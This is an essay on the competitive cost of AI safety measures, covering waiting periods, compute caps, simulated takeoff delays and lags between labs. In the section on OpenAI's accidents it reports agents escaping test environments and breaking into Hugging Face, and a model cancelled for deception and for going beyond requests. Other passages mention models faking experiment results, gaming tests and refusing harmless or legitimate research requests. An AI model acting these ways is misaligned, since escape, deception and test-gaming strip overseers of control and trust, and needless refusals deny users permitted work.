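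A leader that slows down also slows its followers, as long as they depend on it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its arguments for slowing American AI companies by law, since Chinese companies would then have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

In Gan's scenario, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but that contribution shrinks toward zero as the follower catches up. A leader that stops with a six-month lead therefore stays ahead for twelve months. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it progresses faster than the follower could through its own research alone, which at equal capability is about 13% of the leader's full speed. Because chips have diminishing returns, the leader could do this by using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research,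 instead of the usual half. Its lead would still shrink, leaving it less time to react if the follower sped up.

The result depends on the follower having much weaker research. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, the follower makes up the same six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Two American companies with similar chips are closer to the second case, so a careful developer with a lead over such a rival shouldn't count on the rival slowing down with it.

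The developer can try to restrict what the rival learns. If it reduced the rival's diffusion rate to 0.1, its six-month lead would last 50 months instead of 29. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report appear to have had this purpose. But such secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer is being careful, and it would not be worth it if it also kept alignment research from rivals who might use it.

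Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety and to publish all the code and outputs from that work, with limited exceptions. The publication requirement is mainly meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, since their competitors would get anything useful for capability. It would also let every developer copy alignment methods, so a careful developer would no longer have to do all of its alignment work itself.

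## The case that rivals slow down as well

The argument so far assumes that nothing goes wrong for the less careful rival. In practice, the rival may run into technical limits, lose time to its own accidents, or take on some alignment costs itself. These setbacks don't have to slow it much to stop the gap from growing. In the running example, the careful developer works 9.1% more slowly than its rival, so the rival would only have to lose 9.1% of its time, or about 33 days a year, in some way that the careful developer avoids.

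### Plateaus and ceilings

Suppose that after five years the careful developer is 5.5 months behind, and the rival stops improving because nobody knows what to try next. The careful developer can still use the ideas that got the rival that far. Even if it has to rediscover them all, it reaches the rival's level in six months at its own pace. A six-month plateau therefore closes a gap that took five years to build up. A three-month plateau closes half of it, and the gap then takes another 30 months to return to its earlier size.

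If the plateau is permanent, both developers end up at the same ceiling, though the careful developer may still get there too late.

A shortage of chips or electricity is less helpful, because it slows both developers. In the earlier case where growing chip supplies drive all progress, the careful developer's lag settles at 25 days and its capability at 91% of the rival's. If chip supplies grow half as fast, the lag doubles to 50 days and the capability ratio doesn't change. Slower progress helps a careful developer more if it learns from its rival. With a diffusion rate of 0.5, halving the pace of progress raises its capability from 80% to 89% of the rival's, though the lag stays at about two months.

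### Whether AI research is running into limits

Most quantitative forecasts of a slowdown are about chips. Whitfill and colleagues argue that if a developer's computing power for research grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks its agents can complete. They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

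The researchers tested part of this argument on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, models of different sizes share the same training methods, so differences in task length should come from training compute alone. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains shrank for the largest models. The fit improved after the researchers corrected for some large models having too little training data for their size, but they don't consider the test decisive.

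The research group Epoch AI explained in 2025 why chip supplies might grow more slowly. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see a return at one scale before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Developers can shorten some of these waits. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

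It is harder to tell whether AI research is running short of ideas. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction writer, asks whether AI could set off runaway growth even if it did all of its own research. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that developers already spend exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. If he is right, b in the growth equation used earlier would be well below zero, so the capability ratio would settle at some level instead of falling towards zero. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

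Tom Davidson, whose work on takeoff tends to take runaway growth more seriously, examines another reason to doubt it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some new methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a network design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. Researchers who compared old and new methods only in today's largest runs would credit the whole fourfold gain to better ideas, even though much of it also required more chips. In a takeoff driven by software alone, the stock of chips stays fixed, so that part of the gain disappears.

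Davidson concludes that this makes such a takeoff only slightly less likely. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The companies could settle the question by publishing their measurements.

Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with an early plateau. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed had doubled, mostly because of AI assistance. This also weakens the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which leaves out AI labour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), it shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. However, a graph of results over time can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods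 and how much from bigger training runs.

Forecasters have reacted to this kind of evidence. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that METR's findings and a recent update from the AI Futures Project suggest very capable AI may arrive sooner than people had thought. In its proposals for slowing AI, the AI Futures Project aims to delay an intelligence explosion and shows little doubt that one is coming.

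A doubling of speed is compatible with Naam's argument. Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, research can speed up a great deal while AI takes over one task after another, with the boost fading when few tasks remain. But the doubling makes it unwise for a careful developer to count on a plateau in the next year or two. The forecasts of slower chip growth are more plausible over a longer period, but that kind of slowdown helps the careful developer least.

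### What accidents have cost OpenAI

A rival that rushes may have to stop more often. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, compares AI developers to distance runners, who finish sooner if they pace themselves. He argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might be as fast as rushing, or faster. His paper is about slowing all US labs, but the argument applies equally well to one careful developer.

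The pauses followed a series of escapes. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI improved its security, but on September 26, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped again the previous weekend and that OpenAI had halted training for a second time. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline test environments and the company's return to frontier training. The second pause therefore appears to have lasted about a month.

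OpenAI cancelled the release in the same week as the second pause. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond people's requests without checking back for directions. Parrack cites news reports for the pauses and the cancelled release, but not for the failed training runs.

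A month is close to the 33 days a year that would cancel out the careful developer's 10% delay. But OpenAI probably didn't lose a full month of progress, because its staff could still use finished models and prepare the next training run. If it lost half a month, cancelling out the delay would take slightly more than two such pauses a year. The cancelled release is harder to convert into days. It cost OpenAI revenue, but the company may have learned enough from building GPT-6.1 Astra to develop its successor faster and make up some of the lost time.

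Rivals' accidents would have to be much worse to offset a larger alignment cost. A developer that adds a 60-day stop to each 180-day generation loses a quarter of its speed, or 91 days a year. Careful developers have accidents too, so only the additional time that rivals lose to accidents offsets this delay.

OpenAI is also an imperfect example of a careless rival. Nobody forced it to stop training, as far as the public record shows, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's own standard. A developer with no such standard would have released the model on time. Some of what Parrack counts as a cost of carelessness is therefore an alignment cost that OpenAI incurred late.

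Such a rival might still lose time in other ways. A deceptive model makes a poor research assistant, since it may report that a failed experiment succeeded. Outsiders can also slow the rival down. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned behaviour by its agents, and any of them could complain to a court or a regulator.

A month-long investigation, like a fixed waiting period, takes up a larger share of each generation as progress speeds up. This would help a careful developer catch up with a rival that investigates, but it also gives the rival a stronger reason not to.

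### When rivals take on the same cost

OpenAI has also accepted delays before anything went wrong. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking skills might reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a rival slows down as much as the careful developer, the gap between them stops growing. If the rival in the running example slows down half as much, taking 5% longer over each generation, the careful developer is 2.7 months behind after five years instead of 5.5.

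Anthropic hopes to bring this about through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety methods can spread more directly, since other companies can use them.

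Amodei has seen this as an insider but describes it only in general terms, as some "practice X", so outsiders can't check it against particular cases. The effect should also be stronger for some practices than for others. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company publishes its risk assessments, but not whether it quietly abandons a more capable design because nobody could oversee it. Rivals may therefore copy the easy, visible measures and leave the careful developer as the only one taking the more burdensome ones.

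The lag also depends on how quickly the rival follows. If the careful developer takes on its 10% delay a year before its rival does, it falls about a month behind and stays there. If it then adds another measure that causes the same delay, and the rival again takes a year to follow, it loses about another month. A developer that keeps raising its standard therefore keeps falling further behind, even if its rival eventually copies each measure.

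With common rules, a company might not have to wait for rivals to imitate it. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The law Amodei wants would require risk assessments, testing and a waiting period. Such rules have some support inside other companies. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development.

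A rule makes competition fair only if everyone follows it to the same extent. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it. For example, a company could probably train an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would score badly when predicting ordinary text. They think the proposal would be good but would prefer others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify how each company divides its computing power.

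American rules would not cover Chinese developers, so any American company that slowed down would lose time against them. How much time can't be read from China's current lag alone, because Chinese models, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer, owe some of their capability to China's own chips, researchers and data, and some to the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in Chinese research. An American slowdown would also slow much of that part but not the rest, so how far the gap closes depends on the size of each. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation as an influential part that American companies could do something about.

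### Spare computing power

A developer can absorb a large alignment cost if it has far more chips than its rival. Parrack puts the US advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing.

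No single lab controls all of its country's chips. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers can't split all their work into experiments that run side by side. If the same relationship holds for other amounts of computing power, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's scenario.

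Suppose the American lab is the careful developer and the Chinese lab is the less careful rival. The American lab could take up to 90% longer over each generation and still keep pace. With the running example's 10% delay, its research would still be 1.7 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. It could also match the Chinese lab's research with 29% of its chips and use the other 71% for safety, security or customers. Parrack suggests that the United States might instead use twice as much computing power for research as China does. That would leave the American lab 43% of its chips for other purposes and make its research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's.

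A fixed waiting period uses up more of the advantage as generations get shorter. The last column of the table gives the shortest generation, excluding the wait, at which the careful developer could stop completely for 60 days every generation and still keep pace.

| Situation | Computing power compared with the rival's | Research speed compared with the rival's | Largest slowdown it can absorb | Shortest generation for a 60-day wait |
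|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer slightly richer than a domestic rival | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 10% | About 610 days |
| Leading US lab, after its Chinese counterpart doubles its chips | 1.75 times | 1.33 times | 33% | About 180 days |
| One of four equal US labs against all of China's chips | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 52% | 117 days |
| Leading US lab today, on Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 90% | 67 days |
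| All US chips against all of China's | 9 times | 3.1 times | 208% | 29 days |

Within the United States, the leading companies are much closer to the first row. A careful developer needs about 20% more chips than its rival to make up for a 10% delay, and about 75% more to make up for a 60-day stop in every 180-day generation. Parrack's argument therefore gives American companies a reason to slow down together, but much less reason to slow down alone.

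Spare chips are useful even if they don't speed up research, because a country can use them to run more AI workers. Parrack notes that with equally good models, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. He calculates that if China put half of its computing power into research and one US lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for everything else. If three US labs each matched it, the figure would be 15.

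Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States did not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one lab. It estimates that China has enough to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, and perhaps to keep up as American labs move to 300,000–500,000, though a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. In the table, Chinese pooling cuts the slowdown that each of four American labs can absorb to 52%. That is still far more than the slowdown from a 10% delay, but a 60-day wait exceeds the limit once generations are shorter than 117 days.

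Another objection is that export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, could fail while American labs are moving slowly. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which the US government leaves loopholes open and Chinese AI companies use them to catch up with the frontier. If the Chinese lab doubled its chips and the American lab gained none, the largest slowdown the American lab could take without losing its advantage would fall from 90% to 33%. A 60-day wait in every 180-day generation would then be enough to erase that advantage.

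The United States might also lose its lead by accident, for example by misjudging how close China was. Suppose the Chinese lab got three months ahead and the American lab then returned to full speed. If research speed depended only on chips, the American lab would catch up in a little over three months. If better models also speed up research, the American lab starts at a disadvantage. With b at 0.36, as in the earlier example of accelerating growth, it still improves faster because it has more chips, as long as it has at least 17% of the Chinese lab's capability. A three-month gap at the running example's pace leaves it with 71% of that capability, so it would recover unless the Chinese lab's models did something irreversible in the meantime.

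## Which safety costs carry over into the next generation

A careful developer's position after many generations depends on how much of each alignment cost carries over to its next model. Larsen and Dean point out that a measure can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as chips or research labour, or by making the developer use its inputs less efficiently. For example, a developer that avoids designs whose reasoning people can't read may get less capability from the same chips. A measure that does neither is a level cost. It may be expensive, but it won't make the next model worse or delay it.

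Many safety measures only partly slow research. During a waiting period, researchers can't use the newest model but still have the previous one, and when a company postpones a training run, they go on finding better methods. Estimating how much of such a delay reaches later generations requires a simulation of the whole process. Several forecasters have used one built by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group.

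### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a company trying to automate its own research. The company uses chips, human staff and the AIs it has already built to find better training methods. Those methods, together with more chips, produce more capable AIs, which then do a larger part of the next round of research.

AIs speed up this loop by writing code, which gets experiments running sooner, and by supplying what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing promising directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less as the company runs short of chips for experiments. Progress then depends mostly on whether the AIs' taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, a comparison similar to the one that determined the sign of b in the growth equation. If taste improves fast enough,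 each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without new chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and the company needs more chips to get much further.

The modellers run the simulation many times with different assumptions. In some runs the company goes from fully automated AI research to superintelligence within months, and in others the takeoff fizzles out. Three of the milestones matter here:

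- AI research is fully automated when an AI has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all the human researchers obsolete.
- Nearly all white-collar work can be automated when an AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- Superintelligence arrives when an AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

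The later milestones are less reliable, because the simulation converts skill at AI research into general ability very roughly. Only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are the modellers' guesses. Kokotajlo considered the simulation the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

### What a waiting period costs a leading lab

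In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the simulation to estimate how Amodei's proposals would affect a leading lab. If the law made the lab wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in capability research, the lab would fully automate AI research about two months later and be able to automate nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks.

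These figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal, however, covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The delay might be shorter if developers could use small improvements immediately.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest version of the same simulation to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

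| Wait before each new model can help with capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A repeated wait does carry over, because the delay grows from one milestone to the next, but it grows much more slowly than if the lab lost the full wait with every generation. Häggström puts six 14-day waits at 84 days, more than twice the simulated delay of 37 days. Six 60-day waits would total 360 days, nearly three times the simulated 126.

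### Why repeated waits add up slowly

Gould and Bostock's explanation is that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose each new model makes research 40% faster than the last, and researchers must wait 60 days before using it. With the old model, they spend those 60 days on work that would take 43 days with the new one, so they lose 17 days. After six generations, AI has made research about 7.5 times as fast, and the lab has lost 103 days to the waits.

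If the same improvement came in twelve smaller steps, the lab would wait twice as often but lose only 111 days, because the old model would be closer to the new one each time. As the steps get smaller still, the total approaches

total delay = w × ln(S)

where w is the length of the wait and S is how many times faster the AIs' help has made research by the end. With a 60-day wait and S at 7.5, the total is 121 days.

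By this formula, the lab loses more than one full wait once S passes 2.7, which could easily happen during a takeoff. It loses two full waits when S reaches 7.4, three when S reaches 20, and six only if AIs make research 400 times as fast. The formula overstates the delay from a long wait in a fast takeoff, because slower progress also narrows the gap between the lab's newest model and the one it is using. The simulated results fit this pattern, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 2.6 times its own length and a 60-day wait by only 2.1 times.

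This sets the developer back much less than the full stop in the earlier examples, where it fell another 60 days behind with every generation. If research continues during the wait, the number of generations hardly matters. The lag depends on how much the AIs' help with research improves, and it stops growing when new models no longer make research any faster.

The details of the rule therefore matter a lot. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that a developer keeps during training. A developer could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find. During the wait, the developer could keep training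 the model.

Wang considered also forbidding the developer to train the next checkpoint during the wait, which would bring the rule closer to a full stop. Wang rejected this because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better methods would accumulate while training was paused and the developer could use them all at once when it resumed.

### A delayed training run

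The same backlog explains why Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has so little effect in the simulation. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks and can build anything they discover into the training run when it starts, so the new model arrives later but is better than it would have been. The main loss is that they have to work with an older assistant for a while.

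About 5–7% of the delay therefore carries over. If a developer postponed pretraining by six weeks in every six-month generation and lost two or three days each time, its rival would have a growth advantage of 1–2%. That is close to the gap that Christiano thought the world could wait out, and far below the 23% that would result if all work stopped during those six weeks. But each postponement could lose the developer more time if research had become much faster by then, or if some discoveries were useful only in a network trained from scratch.

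A shorter delay can thus slow a company more in the long run than a longer one. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would slow the company more than the six-week delay.

### Limits on computing power

A developer that takes chips away from capability research loses speed immediately. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The cap would cover training runs, experiments, preparing data and running the AIs that assist researchers. It would also cover work that improves both safety and capability, so that a company couldn't get around the cap by relabeling capability research as safety research. Each company would log the jobs on its chips, sort them into categories and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

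Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, much longer than either waiting period would. They aren't very confident about any detail of the proposal, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Their example company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, so a 15% cap cuts that research's computing power by a factor of 4.3. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's scenario, research runs at about 48% of its former speed, and a year's progress takes just over two years.

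A cap is therefore a large rate cost for a company that adopts it alone. If the careful developer kept to 15% while its rival used 64%, it would need 4.3 times as many chips to keep pace. According to Parrack, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which wouldn't quite be enough. Against another American company with a similar number of chips, the careful developer would fall behind quickly.

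The company could recover some of that loss by using the chips for other work. In another of Larsen and Dean's examples, capability research gets 19% of the computing power and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the company could find enough customers, it would earn more and could buy more chips, so the cap would slow research now but speed up the growth of its chip supply.

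How much worse a cap is than a wait depends partly on whether recent progress came from better AI assistants or from more chips. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below 50% once we allow for the extra chips that Anthropic had reason to give its faster researchers. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

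pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI accounted for less than half of the doubling, a developer that lost all its AI assistance would still work at more than 75% of its current speed, compared with about 60% on METR's estimate. A careful developer could then use slightly older assistants without losing much speed, but should be more reluctant to give up chips.

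Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waits for slowing AI, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research at once and a wait has more effect in the long run. This fits the formula above, since a 60-day-old model is almost as useful as a new one while progress is slow but much less useful when AI is improving quickly.

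They also consider waits of several months, and freezes, which bar developers from using any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a wait that would allow only AIs trained at least nine months ago. A developer that adopted a freeze while its rival did not would be in a much worse position than one that adopted a wait, because its assistants would never improve and it would keep falling behind for as long as better assistants helped its rival.

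### How far the results depend on the simulation

The simulation's forecasts have changed a lot. An early version used the length of the coding tasks that AIs could complete to predict when they would take over all of a company's coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that this date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. METR doubted that anyone could measure this parameter well.

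In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) replaced task length with an estimate of how much AIs speed up software engineers at leading companies, acknowledging that nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. After METR published its findings about Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

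An error in these dates would affect a careful developer and its rival alike, so it wouldn't by itself change the gap between them. The speed of the takeoff matters more, and *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) shows that it depends strongly on one assumption. Bodkin's variant of the simulation divides research taste into two skills. The first is finding improvements in small experiments that also work in large training runs. AIs can practise this skill because a large run shows whether they were right. The second is judging whether a better score reflects a real improvement, such as a model that does more useful work. This skill is harder to train because real usefulness is difficult to measure and a model may learn to game the test.

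In the original simulation, research taste improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for the first skill but lets the second improve by only half a standard deviation. AI then becomes able to automate nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If both skills improve at the original rate, this happens in June 2027 in Bodkin's variant, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

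The 20 months between those dates are much longer than any delay from a wait, but they change the lag from only some safety costs. The formula for waits gives the same lag whether AIs take six months or two years to speed up research by a given factor. But a cost that takes a fixed share of the developer's speed, such as a cap, would put the developer further behind in time if takeoff were slower. Counting from January 2027, a developer that takes 10% longer over everything is about two weeks late if its rival reaches the milestone in June 2027, and two and a half months late if the rival reaches it in February 2029.

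Human oversight may also slow research more in Bodkin's variant, where researchers divide their time between building experiments, judging the results and overseeing AI agents. If AIs are slow to learn judgement, the time people spend judging results is especially valuable. A careful developer that assigns its best researchers to oversight might then slow its research more than one that gives up some chips.

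### One developer waiting alone

The simulated delays are how much later a leading lab reaches each milestone because of the measure. They are also the gap between a careful developer and its rival if the two start level, have the same chips and learn nothing from each other. If only the careful developer waits 14 days with each model, it would fully automate AI research about two weeks after its rival and reach superintelligence 37 days after it. With a 60-day wait, the lag in reaching superintelligence would be 126 days.

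In the running example, where capability doubles every six months, a 37-day lag leaves the careful developer with 87% of its rival's capability, and a 126-day lag leaves it with 62%. In a takeoff where capability doubles every month, the figures are 43% and 6%. By Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, a 37-day lead would be decisive only if technology were advancing about 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a 126-day lead only if it were advancing about 87 times as fast.

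These figures could be too high or too low. If the careful developer learned from its rival's models, the lag would be shorter. The lag would be longer if a company whose model fell behind lost customers and bought fewer chips, which the simulation leaves out because it takes the growth of the chip supply as given. That effect might matter little in a takeoff lasting a few months, since companies order chips and build data centres long in advance. It would matter more on Bodkin's slower path.

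If only one developer waits, the wait may delay the arrival of superintelligence by less than the simulation suggests. Suppose the careful developer starts three weeks ahead of its rival and adopts the 14-day wait, which delays its own superintelligence by 37 days. The rival then gets there 16 days before it, and superintelligence arrives only 21 days later than it would have without the wait. The delay would be the full 37 days only if the rival were at least 37 days behind or waited too.

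### When customers bear the cost

Some safety work needn't slow research at all. In Larsen and Dean's first example, the company uses 4% of its computing power on filters that check for misuse. In the later example, where it serves many more customers, the share rises to 11%. In both cases the filters need about a fifth as much computing power as the service they protect. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why filters are usually a level cost. The computing power they need rises with the number of customers rather than the amount of research, and it doesn't carry over to the next model.

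The same filters can slow research if the company runs them on chips its researchers would otherwise use. Suppose this reduces capability research from 64% of the company's computing power to 60%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the company works about 3% more slowly. At the running example's steady pace, it would be nearly two months behind after five years. If the company freed up the chips by serving fewer customers instead, its research would not slow.

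*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can get extra computing power for safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each capability, but the lab also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models.

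If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a lab can reduce it to 51% by shifting resources from serving customers to safety work, provided it does much of that work early. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers these figures by less than one percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. On these assumptions, a careful developer could get nearly all the available safety at a cost that does not compound across generations.

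Gan's result only partly answers the claim that safety must slow a developer down, because it assumes the lab already has a committed supply of chips. A real company that served fewer customers would have less money for its next data centre. Gan also assumes a rate at which safety research reduces the danger, but nobody knows the true rate. The result is most useful for a developer that has already paid for its chips and expects a short takeoff.

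### Missing knowledge and weaker models

Removing dangerous material from the training data makes the model itself less capable. Suppose a developer leaves out material about cyberattacks, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the previous model scored 30%, the developer still gets five sixths of the improvement it could have had.

If the developer leaves out the same material next time, the next model will have a similar gap in its knowledge. The gap won't necessarily grow, because a new training run starts from the data and not from the old model's weaknesses. But it could grow if each model wrote much of the training material for its successor, since a model that knows little about hacking would write poor exercises on it. The gap could also slow research if the missing material taught skills that researchers need, such as finding faults in complicated software,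 though a lower hacking score doesn't show whether the model is worse at designing experiments.

Safety training can reduce capability in a similar way, for example if a model learns to refuse some harmless requests. Developers usually do this training after pretraining, so they can keep a copy of the pretrained network and build later versions from it. A successor with its own pretraining run would not inherit the loss directly. It would inherit some of the loss if the developer trained it on the safer model's answers, or if researchers had to use the safer model to build it and that model refused to help with legitimate work. In the second case, the developer could give its researchers a version with fewer restrictions, but would lose some of the protection the training was meant to provide.

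A delayed public release is the hardest of these costs to classify. It appears to be a level cost if the company's own researchers can use the model during the delay, unless the next model also depends on data from customers. Bodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Larsen and Dean's example company already trains on some of its customers' use. If Reed is right, a developer that holds back its model for several months misses data that its rival is collecting, and its next model will be weaker in the fields that data would have covered.

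## Whether measured leads between developers widen or shrink

If disadvantages compound, developers that are behind should fall further behind every year, but their lags should level off if they can learn enough from the leaders. Testers have compared developers that differ in chips, money and location, but nobody can observe two that differ only in caution. Most of these comparisons involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The strongest of these models come mostly from Chinese developers, which have far fewer chips than the leading American labs.

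The effect of caution alone would be hard to see in such data. In the running example, a careful developer that learns nothing from its rival falls 33 days further behind each year. A shortage of chips has a much larger effect. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, a Chinese lab that learned nothing from anyone else would fall more than five months further behind each year, which would show up even in crude measurements.

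### How far behind followers have been

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or better score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and its Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

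By this measure, the lag at launch roughly halved, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A Chinese lab working in isolation would have fallen about ten months further behind over that period.

A follower's lag is smallest when it launches a model, though, and then grows by a day every day until its next model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch in July. Unless another open model overtook it, the open-weight lag must have reached more than six months just before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

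Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. In October 2025 it put the average lag of the best open-weight models at 3 months, or 7 points on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at 4 months, or 8 points. That one-point increase is small compared with the margin of error on a single model's score, which is about ten points wide. The lag can be longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in hacking for the best open model of October 2026.

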